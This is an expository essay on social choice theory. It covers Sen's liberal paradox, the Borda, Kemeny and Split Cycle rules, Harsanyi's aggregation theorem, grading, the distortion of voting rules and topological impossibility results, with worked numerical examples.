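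Sen showed in 1970 that even the Pareto condition, which seems the hardest to give up, can conflict with personal liberty. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine do so. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and least like nobody to read it. If each person's reading is their own business, nobody reading the book should rank above the prude reading it, and the libertine reading it should rank above nobody reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so respecting their unanimous preference completes a cycle. The argument does not use the independence condition. One response is to give a unanimous preference less weight when it rests on wishes about what someone else reads, but then agreement alone no longer settles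 a collective ranking.

### The Borda and Kemeny rules

Without the independence condition, a rule can use everything on a ballot to compare two alternatives. Suppose 60 people rank ABC and 40 rank BCA. Under the Borda rule, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so the collective ranking is BAC. If C withdraws and nobody changes how they rank A and B, A beats B by 60 to 40. C's presence therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though all 100 people rank C below B.

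This happens because the Borda rule counts how many places apart each person ranks A and B. Each of the 60 puts A one place above B, while each of the 40 puts B two places above A, which gives B a lead of 80 − 60 = 20 points. A supporter of the rule can say that B is a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last, while a critic can say that A is the favourite of 60 percent.

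Adding more alternatives like C would make the effect larger. Suppose 90 people out of 100 rank A first and B second, followed by nine inferior versions of B. The other 10 rank B first, then the nine versions, and A last. B beats A by 10 points, although nine in ten people prefer A. Whoever controls the list of alternatives can therefore greatly influence the result.

The Kemeny rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, stays closer to majority voting. For every possible ranking, it counts the times a voter disagrees with that ranking about a pair of alternatives, and it chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements. If the majority verdicts on pairs already form a ranking, that ranking wins, so the rule gives ABC in the 60–40 example.

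Its main use is in resolving cycles. Suppose nine people vote, with four ranking ABC, three CAB and two BCA. A beats B by a margin of 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. The six possible rankings compare as follows:

| Ranking | Disagreements about A and B | Disagreements about B and C | Disagreements about C and A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| CAB | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
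| ACB | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| BCA | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| BAC | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| CBA | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

The Kemeny rule picks ABC, which overrides only the narrow majority for C over A. Condorcet's advice to ignore the weakest majority gives the same answer. The Kemeny rule is also clear for longer lists, where Condorcet's instructions were too vague, but finding the best ranking can then take a lot of computation. Like the Borda rule, it violates independence. If B withdraws, C beats A 5–4, so the order of A and C depends on whether B is present.

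### The dispute over independence

Arrow's argument from observability does not show that anything is wrong with these results, because the third alternative is on the ballot in both examples. Bengt Hansson noticed another gap in the argument, which concerns the available alternatives, while Arrow's condition applies to every possible selection from them.

Spoilers provide a better argument. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) simplifies the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The city used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. In the simplified version, 37 voters rank the candidates Republican, Democrat, Progressive, 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican, and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat is eliminated first, and the Progressive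 then beats the Republican 63–37. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive 66–34.

Independence does not directly cover a candidate who stays out of the race, just as it does not directly cover the dead candidate in Arrow's example. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, addresses this by treating such a candidate as one whom everybody ranks last. The Republican's popularity then does not change how anyone ranks the Democrat against the Progressive, so under independence it cannot affect their collective order either.

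Independence would also remove one reason to lie, since voters under the Borda rule can help their favourite by pretending to dislike its main rival. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that the method was intended for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed the method centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

This is a good reason to worry about the Borda rule, but not enough reason to insist on independence. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that, if at least three alternatives can win, every non-dictatorial rule for choosing a single winner from rankings sometimes rewards dishonest voting. The practical questions are how often a rule does so and how much voters must know to exploit it.

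Gerry Mackie objects that Arrow's condition stretches the meaning of "irrelevant". He argues that voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore, but their opinions of Ralph Nader were not, because Nader was on the ballot. This shows that a voting rule can legitimately use information about Nader, but not that using it will improve the result.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives an example where the extra information matters. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. A distribution is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket, so checking this requires knowing how they would feel about swapping baskets. Someone proposes moving an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann. Both want more fruit, so Ann favors the move and Bob opposes it, whatever their tastes. Independence therefore prevents the collective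 ranking of these two distributions from depending on which one is free of envy. Anyone who thinks envy should count has a reason to reject independence that is unrelated to elections.

### Weaker forms of independence

Maskin wants to prevent spoilers while keeping some evidence of how strongly people feel. Suppose a person values three alternatives, x, y and z, at a high, a middling and a low level, and we have no prior reason to associate any alternative with any level. If the person ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y runs from high to low, but if z ranks above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. So people who rank z between x and y care more, on average, about the difference between x and y than people who don't.

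Maskin's modified condition takes this into account by requiring the collective ranking of x against y to be the same in two profiles if each person ranks x and y the same way in both and places the same number of alternatives between them. Maskin combines it with an unrestricted domain, equal treatment of people and of alternatives, and positive responsiveness. He also adds two technical requirements. The first is continuity. The second is that if separate parts of a population arrive at the same strict ranking, the top alternative in that ranking must also come first for the whole population. The Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions.

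The 60–40 example shows how the argument works:

1. Start with three equal blocs that rank ABC, BCA and CAB. A and B must tie, because any reason to put A above B would equally put B above C and C above A.
2. In this profile, two thirds of the people place A directly above B, and the other third rank BCA. By Maskin's condition, A and B tie in every profile that fits this description.
3. If fewer than two thirds place A directly above B and the rest rank BCA, positive responsiveness puts B above A. In the example only 60 percent do, so B wins.

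Maskin's condition excludes plurality and instant-runoff voting, but Holliday and Pacuit argue that it does not really prevent spoilers. Their counterexample is a smaller version of the same profile, in which three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA. A would win without C, and most voters prefer A to C, but adding C makes A lose. Maskin's definition covers only spoilers who change the result by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top, so it does not count C, who is nobody's first choice.

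The objection seems right whenever people can add alternatives strategically. Maskin's inference about strength of feeling assumes that an observer cannot tell the alternatives apart in advance, and nine inferior versions of B are easy to tell apart from A. Although Maskin points out that a society may choose its rule long before it knows the alternatives, the people who later propose them will know the rule.

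Holliday and Pacuit's own replacement starts from the idea that a cycle can undermine one candidate's win over another even if nobody changes how they rank the two. If three people rank ABC, BAC and CAB, majority voting gives the ranking ABC, and A's 2–1 win over B is convincing. If the second person moves C above A, the ballots form Condorcet's cycle. Everyone still ranks A and B as before, but there is now no more reason to accept A's win than B's win over C or C's win over A, and accepting all three would leave no winner. Holliday and Pacuit call the assumption that A must still defeat B the "Fallacy of IIA".

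The weaker condition, Coherent IIA, requires A's defeat of B to carry over from one profile to another only when the second is no less coherent than the first. This means that everyone ranks A and B as before, and the only other changes are removing other alternatives or reducing the majority margins on other pairs. Such changes cannot create or strengthen a cycle.

The proposed rule, Split Cycle, first marks the win with the smallest margin in each majority cycle, or all of the smallest if several are equal. It then discards all the marked wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated alternative is a winner. In the cycle with margins of 5, 3 and 1, the rule discards C's win over A, which leaves A as the only undefeated alternative.

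At least one alternative is always undefeated. If every alternative were defeated by another, we could move from each alternative to one that defeats it, and on a finite list we would eventually return to one we had already visited. That would give us a cycle in which every win had survived, which is impossible because the weakest win in a cycle never survives.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that a winner under Split Cycle remains a winner when a new alternative is added, if a majority prefers it to the newcomer. In the 60–40 example, A therefore wins with or without C. They also show that Split Cycle satisfies Coherent IIA and five less controversial conditions, and that it recognises every defeat recognised by any other rule that satisfies them. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) adds two conditions that make Split Cycle the only possible rule.

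Split Cycle gives up the collective ranking. In the nine-person example, A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C, because a majority prefers C to A. If B were unavailable, those defeats would not settle the choice between A and C, and a recount would favour C 5–4. A losing alternative can therefore affect who wins. Holliday and Pacuit accept this result because a majority prefers B to C, and they do not think C is entitled to win merely because it would have won in B's absence.

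Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that weakening independence still leaves some person with a veto if the collective order of two alternatives cannot reverse while everyone's preferences between them stay the same. This holds with four or more alternatives, for any rule that meets the Pareto condition and always produces a ranking. The Borda rule avoids this only because it allows such reversals. Blau and Deb's theorem rules out the opposite compromise of keeping full independence and requiring only an absence of cycles. Holliday and Pacuit avoid both results by weakening independence and the ordering condition together.

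Split Cycle can also leave many alternatives undefeated, including five of the six candidates in one of Holliday and Pacuit's examples. With the three blocs of a million, every margin is the same, so the rule discards every win and all three alternatives survive. The Borda rule also gives a three-way tie, and under the Kemeny rule ABC, BCA and CAB are equally good. No rule that treats all people equally and all alternatives equally can break this tie, because the rankings contain nothing that favours one alternative over another. A group that must choose needs a tiebreaker, such as a lottery or another vote, or some information besides the rankings.

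## Adding strength of preference to the rankings

Strength of feeling is the most obvious thing to add to the rankings. In the population of three equal blocs, the million people who rank ABC might be delighted with A and miserable with C, while the other two million barely care. That would be a reason to choose A.

Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even if we could measure the strength of each person's preferences, we would still have no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference.

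### Measuring without comparing

In 1970 Amartya Sen distinguished measuring utility from comparing it between people, and proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds if we can measure it but not compare it. Measuring here means giving each person's utilities numbers whose differences are meaningful, so that moving from C to B can matter twice as much to someone as moving from B to A. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we cannot compare utilities between people, multiplying one person's numbers by ten adds no information and should not change the collective ranking.

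Independence and free rescaling together remove all information except the order in which each person ranks the alternatives. Suppose a person's utilities for x and y are 8 and 0 in one profile and 6 and 5 in another. The preference looks much stronger in the first profile, but dividing all of this person's numbers there by eight and adding five turns 8 and 0 into 6 and 5, and this rescaling must not change the result. Under independence, only the numbers for x and y affect the ranking of that pair. Everyone else's numbers can be rescaled in the same way, so two profiles must give the same result for x and y whenever each person prefers the same alternative in both. The rule therefore uses only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

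Comparing utilities between people removes the obstacle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes which ranking rules each kind of comparison allows. If we can compare people's gains and losses, we can rank alternatives by total utility, as classical utilitarians do. If we can only tell who is better off than whom, we can rank alternatives by the position of the worst-off person, a version of John Rawls's difference principle. Even a shared zero, such as a poverty line, lets us rank alternatives by how few people fall below it, using one designated person's preference to break ties. All these rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities.

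A rule that maximises total utility and one that gives priority to the worst-off can rank the same alternatives differently. If A gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and B gives each of them 5, then A has the larger total (19 against 15) but B is better for the worst-off person. In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers showed that, if we can compare both levels and gains of utility between people, a few more requirements leave only these two kinds of rule. The main requirements are that the rule treats people alike, that people who are indifferent between all the alternatives do not affect the result, and that the person who will be best off whichever alternative is chosen does not always get their way. The rule must either maximise the total, except perhaps when breaking ties, or give priority to the worst-off person, then to the second worst-off, and so on.

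### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi had already argued for adding utilities in 1955, starting from choices under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to obtain utilities from preferences between lotteries. Suppose someone ranks A first, C second and B last, and is indifferent between getting C for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. If we set this person's utility at 60 for A and 0 for B, then C must be worth 40. Someone whose preferences obey expected utility theory ranks all lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability.

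Greaves sets out the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's ordering of lotteries and the overall ordering must obey expected utility theory. Under a Pareto condition, a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for somebody. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight positive.

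Two people are enough to show why:

1. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall. Social utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities.
2. Suppose one outcome gives the two people utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Tossing a coin between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 5.
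3. Society also obeys expected utility theory, so the social utility of the coin toss is exactly halfway between the social utilities of the two outcomes. By step 1, the same is true of any outcome that gives each person 5 for certain.
4. This holds for every pair of outcomes and every probability, so social utility cannot curve upwards or downwards between them. It must be a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added.

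Critics who care about fairness object to step 3. If the two unequal outcomes are equally good overall, society must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the prize to the first person. Peter Diamond replied in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives the second person a chance. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and disagreement about them raises a separate problem.

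Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. A person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so doubling someone's numbers and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged. The Pareto condition restricts only the sign of the weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that weights can be negative if the condition covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, and that the strong version makes them all positive. Even if all weights are positive, one citizen in a million could have a thousand times the weight of any other.

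Sen also objected that Harsanyi's weights might change whenever people's utilities did. Mongin answered by proving a version of the theorem for many profiles, in which adding an independence condition makes one set of weights apply whatever utilities people have. This does not contradict Sen's impossibility result, because fixed weights already compare utilities between people. If we could multiply any one person's utilities by ten without affecting the result, only one person could have a non-zero weight, and that person would be a dictator.

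Another dispute is about what the numbers measure. The person who values C at 40 may think C nearly as good as A, or may dislike gambling. Sen and John Weymark therefore objected that adding these numbers does not necessarily add well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi settled an ambiguity rather than confusing two quantities. That seems a fair defence of Harsanyi's use of the word, but Greaves accepts the objection about weights, which is more serious for anyone who has to combine actual preferences.

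### Two scales, two winners

A common way to set the weights is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale, which is called normalising them. One method makes each person's utilities add up to the same total. Another gives everyone's favourite the same value and everyone's least favourite zero. Both sound fair, but they can choose different winners, as they do here:

| | A (total 100) | B (total 100) | C (total 100) | A (0 to 100) | B (0 to 100) | C (0 to 100) |
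|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| Person 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 11 |
| Sum | 120 | 130 | 50 | 200 | 167 | 78 |

B wins if each person's points add up to 100, and A wins if each person's scale runs from 0 to 100. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, including their preferences between lotteries. Switching to the second scale multiplies the points of persons 1 and 2 by 5/3 but person 3's by only 10/9, so person 3 loses a third of their weight relative to the others. The first method favours people who care almost entirely about one alternative. The second gives everyone the same distance between best and worst, even if one person is choosing between mild inconveniences and another between health and illness.

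Normalising also makes the result depend on other alternatives again, which independence was meant to prevent. Suppose there is also a fourth alternative, D, which everyone ranks last or joint last. Persons 1 and 2 think D is as far below their previous last choice as that choice is below their favourite, while person 3 thinks D is as bad as A. On the scale from 0 to 100, person 1's value for B rises from 0 to 50 and person 2's rises from 67 to 83. A still has 200 points, but B now has 233 and wins because adding D changed the scales for persons 1 and 2.

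### Grades

Grades such as "excellent", "good" and "poor" contain more information than rankings but do not require anyone to measure a difference. Suppose three people have Condorcet's rankings and grade the alternatives like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (ABC) | excellent | good | terrible |
| Person 2 (BCA) | terrible | acceptable | poor |
| Person 3 (CAB) | good | poor | excellent |
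| Median | good | acceptable | poor |

Ranking the alternatives by their median grades gives ABC, although majority voting gives a cycle. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that grading can avoid Arrow's impossibility. They developed majority judgment, a method that uses more of the information in the grades than the median alone.

With an odd number of people, the simple median meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Grades come in a fixed order, so medians cannot form a cycle. Independence holds because the grades given to C do not affect the medians of A and B. If everyone grades A above B, A's median is higher too. Nobody is a dictator, because if one person grades A above B and everyone else swaps those two grades, B's median is higher than A's.

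Arrow came to take this possibility seriously. In a 2012 interview he described voters sorting options into three or four classes, such as "very good" and "bad". He said this was "not included in my theorem" and "changes the nature of voting".

However, the method works only if people mean the same thing by the same grade. Suppose person 2 is a harsh marker, whose "acceptable", "poor" and "terrible" mean what others call "excellent", "good" and "acceptable". If person 2 adopts the others' usage, all three alternatives have a median of "good", and the ranking ABC becomes a three-way tie. Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a "common language", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia they do not define this precisely. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ greatly, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility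 result closely related to Arrow's applies. A common language is thus a form of interpersonal comparison, and there is good reason to doubt that millions of people all share one.

Ranking options by their median grade can also override an enormous majority. Suppose 500,000 harsh voters grade x "poor" and y "terrible", 500,000 generous voters grade x "excellent" and y "good", and one more voter grades x "poor" and y "acceptable". The median is "poor" for x and "acceptable" for y, so y wins, although a million people prefer x and only one prefers y.

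### What rankings can cost

If voters have comparable utilities but report only rankings, a voting rule may choose an alternative that provides less total utility than another would. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of this loss called distortion. It is the ratio of the best alternative's total utility to that of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings.

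*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two alternatives. Suppose 50 people prefer A and 50 prefer B, and each person's utilities for the two add up to 1. The rule might pick A when A's supporters are almost indifferent, valuing each option at about 1/2, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. A then provides about 25 units of utility, and B would have provided about 75, three times as much. Picking B risks the same loss. Tossing a coin provides about 50 on average, which reduces the ratio to 1.5.

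The possible loss grows with the number of alternatives. With 16 alternatives, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least one person in 16, and each of these people values it at 1/16 or more. Its total value to n people is therefore at least n/256. No alternative can be worth more than n in total, so the distortion is at most 256. With m alternatives, the limit is m². Distortion has no limit under the Borda rule, because the rule can elect an alternative that nobody ranks first, which may be worth nothing to anyone.

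No other rule that always picks a single alternative does much better than plurality. Suppose n voters form 14 equal blocs, each with a different favourite among the 16 alternatives. Seven blocs rank X second, and the other seven rank Y second, where X and Y are the two alternatives that are nobody's favourite. A rule that picks X or Y may pick something worthless to everyone. If it picks the favourite of a bloc that ranks X second, the people in that bloc may value all 16 alternatives equally, while everyone who ranks Y second values Y as highly as their favourite. The winner may then provide a total value of only n/224, while Y provides more than n/4, which is over 56 times as much. The worst-case loss roughly quadruples when the number of alternatives doubles.

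Choosing at random can reduce the loss to the order of √m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found the first rule to achieve this, matching a lower bound others had already proved. For 16 alternatives, the rule tosses a coin. On heads, it picks one of the 16 at random. On tails, it draws a committee of four from a lottery over representative committees and picks one member at random. The lottery ensures that, for any alternative, on average at most a quarter of the population prefer it to all four members.

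The people who prefer the best alternative to every committee member contribute at most n/4 to its total. Everyone else likes some committee member at least as much, so the four members' combined total is at least as large as the rest. A random alternative provides n/16 on average, which is a quarter of n/4, and a random member provides on average a quarter of the committee's combined total. Together, these two averages are at least a quarter of the best possible welfare. The rule uses each procedure with probability one half, so it guarantees at least an eighth of the best possible welfare on average, compared with 1/256 for plurality.

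These guarantees cover the worst possible utilities, which real voters may not have. They also depend on how the utilities are normalised, and that choice sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Better information can make the guarantees much stronger. Ebadian and colleagues cite a result of Amanatidis and others that asking each person a few questions about their utilities, in addition to their ranking, keeps the distortion below a fixed limit. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. The guarantees also improve if utilities depend linearly on d features of the alternatives. For that case, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives a rule with distortion of order √d, however many alternatives there are.

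### When disagreement is distance

The losses are far smaller if people and alternatives are points in a space and everyone ranks the alternatives from nearest to furthest. The rule uses only these rankings, without the locations of the points. The only assumption about distances is that they obey the triangle inequality, so going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. The best alternative is now the one with the smallest total distance from the population, and distortion compares the total distance of the rule's choice with that minimum.

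An example with two alternatives again shows that no rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3. If 50 people stand where B is and 50 stand halfway between A and B, slightly preferring A, the vote is tied, but A's total distance is three times B's. *Approximating optimal social choice under metric preferences*, the paper that introduced this setting in 2015, proved that Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head wins, has a distortion of 5. It also proved that plurality and the Borda rule have a distortion of 2m − 1 for m alternatives, or 31 for 16. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves 3.

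Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns to remove a point from whichever alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the alternative that loses the last point wins. Whenever someone removes a point, the eventual winner still has at least one, so this person likes the winner at least as much as the alternative that loses the point. We can therefore pair each person v with the person u who contributed that point, and v likes the winner at least as much as u's favourite. The bound follows in three steps, where o is the alternative with the smallest total distance:

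1. The winner is no further from v than u's favourite is.
2. The distance from v to u's favourite is at most the length of the route from v to o, from o to u, and from u to u's favourite.
3. The last part of that route is no longer than the distance from u to o. So v's distance to the winner is at most v's distance to o plus twice u's distance to o.

Everyone appears once as v and once as u, so adding up these distances gives at most three times the total distance to o.

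Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that a Condorcet winner also has a distortion of at most 3. Plurality Veto offers the same guarantee when there is a majority cycle, so by this measure a cycle need not make the outcome worse. The three blocs of a million can have an alternative whose average distance from them is at most three times the minimum. But this result relies on the strong assumption that everyone's distances can be measured in the same unit. That already involves comparing people, and it leaves no room for two people who hold the same position but care about it to very different degrees.

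Random choice lowers the bound further. Picking a random person's favourite gives a distortion just below 3, and a 2024 rule achieved 2.753. In 2026, two papers reached 2.5 and *Draw, Then Draw* reached 2.1441. Cai and colleagues then proved that some rule achieves 2.1248. The main ideas in their analysis came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No rule can do better than 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains.

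*Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects results on how much a rule needs to know. For random choice, the best possible guarantees are:

| What the rule knows | Best possible distortion |
|---|---|
| Which alternative wins each head-to-head vote | 4 |
| The share of votes in each head-to-head vote | 3 |
| How often people hold each ranking of every three alternatives | 7/3, or about 2.33 |
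| Everyone's full ranking | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Most of these rules may spread the choice over many alternatives. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, show that a lottery between only two alternatives, with suitable probabilities, can always achieve a distortion below 3. The improvement they prove for every election is tiny, but if half the population share a favourite, a two-way lottery achieves 7/3. No method restricted to two alternatives can guarantee a distortion below 7/3 in general.

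A rule that does well under one set of assumptions can do terribly under the other. The rule of Ebadian and colleagues gives every alternative some chance of winning, even one arbitrarily far from every voter, so its metric distortion is unlimited. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) offers a randomised rule as a compromise for people who do not know which assumptions fit. The rule keeps metric distortion as close to 3 as desired. For utilities that add up to 1, its distortion is worse than the best possible order, √m, only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m.

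## Positions in a space: averages, medians and stable centres

The results on distance in the previous section apply to choices among listed alternatives. A group that can adopt any point in the space, such as any tax rate or any division of a budget, can also average its members' positions.

### The mean

Any finite list of numbers or points has a mean. For points, we average each coordinate separately. The mean treats people equally, matches their position when they all agree, and moves only slightly when one person moves slightly. If each person's loss is the squared distance between their favourite point and the chosen one, the mean also minimises the total loss. Majority cycles do not affect the mean because calculating it doesn't involve comparing alternatives in pairs.

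However, people who know that a group will adopt the mean have a reason to exaggerate. Francis Galton described this problem in 1907 and recommended the median instead, according to *The Dimensions of Consensus* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2018). Suppose that 60 percent of a population want a budget of 40, the rest want 60, and people may report any number from 0 to 100. Honest reports give a mean of 48. If the minority report 100, the mean rises to 64. The majority can then report 0, which lowers it to 40, and neither side can do better. But if the scale ran to 200, the minority could report 150 and get a mean of 60 even if the majority reported 0. Whoever sets the limits of the scale therefore decides which side gets the budget it wants. With no limits, one extreme report can put the mean of a million numbers anywhere. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person in a million can move the mean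 by only 0.0001, so in a large population the danger comes from groups that exaggerate together.

The mean also depends on the units. Suppose three people want cars to use 5, 10 and 20 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. The mean is about 11.7 litres. In kilometres per litre, the same wishes are 20, 10 and 5. Their mean is about 11.7 kilometres per litre, which is about 8.6 litres per 100 kilometres. The median is 10 litres per 100 kilometres either way, because converting the units reverses the order but leaves the same person's wish in the middle.

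Finally, the mean may not be an available option. If half of a country wants to drive on the left and half on the right, the average position is the middle of the road, which is much worse than whichever side a majority vote or a coin toss would pick.

### Positions arranged in a circle

On a circle, the problem affects more than the mean. Suppose two people are choosing a compass direction to walk in, and they agree to go halfway between their favourites, measured the shorter way round. One wants to go north (0°). If the other wants 179°, they walk at 89.5°, almost due east. If the second person's choice shifts by two degrees to 181°, the shorter way round is on the other side, and they walk almost due west, nearly the opposite direction.

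Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that every fair rule has jumps like this. Chèze (2016), in *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox*, states the theorem for spheres of any dimension, including the circle: no rule can treat people alike, adopt any position that everyone shares, and be continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when people's positions change gradually. Chichilnisky's circle came from economics, where it represents simple preferences about two public goods, as *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) explains. Each person wants to move in some direction, such as more of one good and less of the other.

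The proof for the circle counts how many times the result goes round. Suppose that n people use a rule with all three properties.

1. Keep everyone else still and move person 1 once around the circle. The result moves without jumping and ends where it began, so it has gone round a whole number of times. Call this number a. It is zero if the result only moves back and forth, and negative if it goes round the other way.
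2. The number a does not depend on where the others are standing. Moving them gradually could change it only gradually, and a whole number cannot change gradually.
3. The rule treats people alike, so a is the same whichever person moves.
4. If all n people go round one after another, the result goes round na times in total.
5. If they all go round together, the result must go with them, because they always agree. It therefore goes round once.
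6. We can gradually change the first kind of movement into the second by letting each person start a little earlier, until they all move at the same time. By the reasoning in step 2, the number of turns stays the same, so na = 1.

No whole number a satisfies this equation if n is 2 or more. With two people, each would have to turn the result through half a circle, which would not return it to its starting point.

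Samaga (2018), in *On the homotopy type of choice spaces*, proves the same equation for holes of higher dimension and uses it to identify which spaces allow such a rule. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal had found in 1983 that, for connected spaces built from finitely many simple pieces, a rule exists for every number of people if and only if the space is contractible. A contractible space can shrink gradually to a single point without leaving itself. A line, a disc and a solid cube are contractible, and the mean works on all three. A circle is not contractible, because its hole cannot close without tearing the circle. Shmuel Weinberger later showed that the space must be contractible if a rule exists for even one fixed number of people, two or more.

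Samaga also considers continuous rules that adopt any position held by more than half the people but need not treat people alike. On a circle, these rules are also impossible with three or more people. If one person goes round the circle while the others stay together, the others are a majority, so the result doesn't move. Each person therefore contributes zero turns to the result, which contradicts the requirement that it make one turn when everyone goes round together.

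Rankings of three alternatives also form a circle. Swapping neighbouring alternatives takes us from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB and back to ABC. Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, are evenly spaced around this circle, like walking directions 120° apart. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, places rankings with one tie between the neighbouring strict rankings and shows that rankings of more alternatives form spheres. Because the list of rankings is finite, Fang replaces continuity with a different condition. If people turn some of their strict preferences into ties, the collective ranking may lose strict preferences but may not gain or reverse any. A rule that meets this condition, treats people alike and respects complete agreement can exist only if every connected part of the set of allowed rankings is contractible, meaning that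 it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. The full circle is not contractible, but the set of single-peaked rankings with B in the middle is, because it covers only the arc from ABC to CBA. Contractibility does not guarantee that such a rule exists, but Fang constructs one for single-peaked preferences over three alternatives.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) relates more closely to Arrow's theorem. It represents rankings and cycles as parts of a surface and restates the theorem as a claim about whether that surface has a consistent orientation, unlike a Möbius strip, for example.

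Chichilnisky's theorem is weakest in its demand for continuity. Every close election can turn on one vote, and few people think this makes elections incoherent, though it is reasonable to want small errors in recording people's positions to have small effects. A group choosing a direction could draw an arrow of the same length for each person's preference, add the arrows, and follow the sum. If 510,000 people out of a million want to go north and 490,000 south, one person changing their mind rotates the result by less than a hundredth of a degree. The method fails only when the arrows cancel or nearly cancel, as they would for three equal blocs 120° apart.

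Even then, the group could decide that it has no preferred direction. This adds the centre of the circle to the possible positions, and the resulting disc is contractible. Fang similarly leaves out the ranking that ties every alternative, because including it would make any set of rankings contractible. The theorem is therefore best understood as showing that a rule must jump somewhere if it gives every balanced population a definite answer. That is a much smaller difficulty than having no reasonable way to combine positions.

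### Medians taken one issue at a time

When preferences on a single line are single-peaked, the median gives people no reason to exaggerate and beats every other position. A natural extension to several issues is to take the median on each one separately. Gershkov and colleagues note that honest voting remains the best strategy on every issue if people's losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred position. But the outcome depends on how the group divides the decision into issues.

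The US Congress changed this division in 1974. It had been voting on spending requests one at a time, and a new budget act required it to settle the total first. Suppose three legislators have these wishes, in billions of dollars of extra spending:

| | Education | Defence | Total | Education minus defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Legislator 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
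| Legislator 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

If the legislators vote on education and defence separately, both increases fail 2–1 and nothing changes. If they vote on the total and then on the difference, they spend 12 billion more and split it equally. They have the same preferences and vote honestly by majority rule in both cases. The mean is 4 billion for each programme either way.

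Voting on the total works better here. The sum of squared distances is 216, compared with 288 for separate votes and a minimum of 192 at the mean. Gershkov and colleagues show that voting on the total is often better when wishes on the two issues are unrelated but follow the same distribution. They also show that separate medians at most double the smallest possible loss, even when the issues are divided badly, because the mean and median of a distribution are never more than one standard deviation apart. For concentrated distributions called log-concave, voting on totals and differences increases the loss by no more than about 14 percent.

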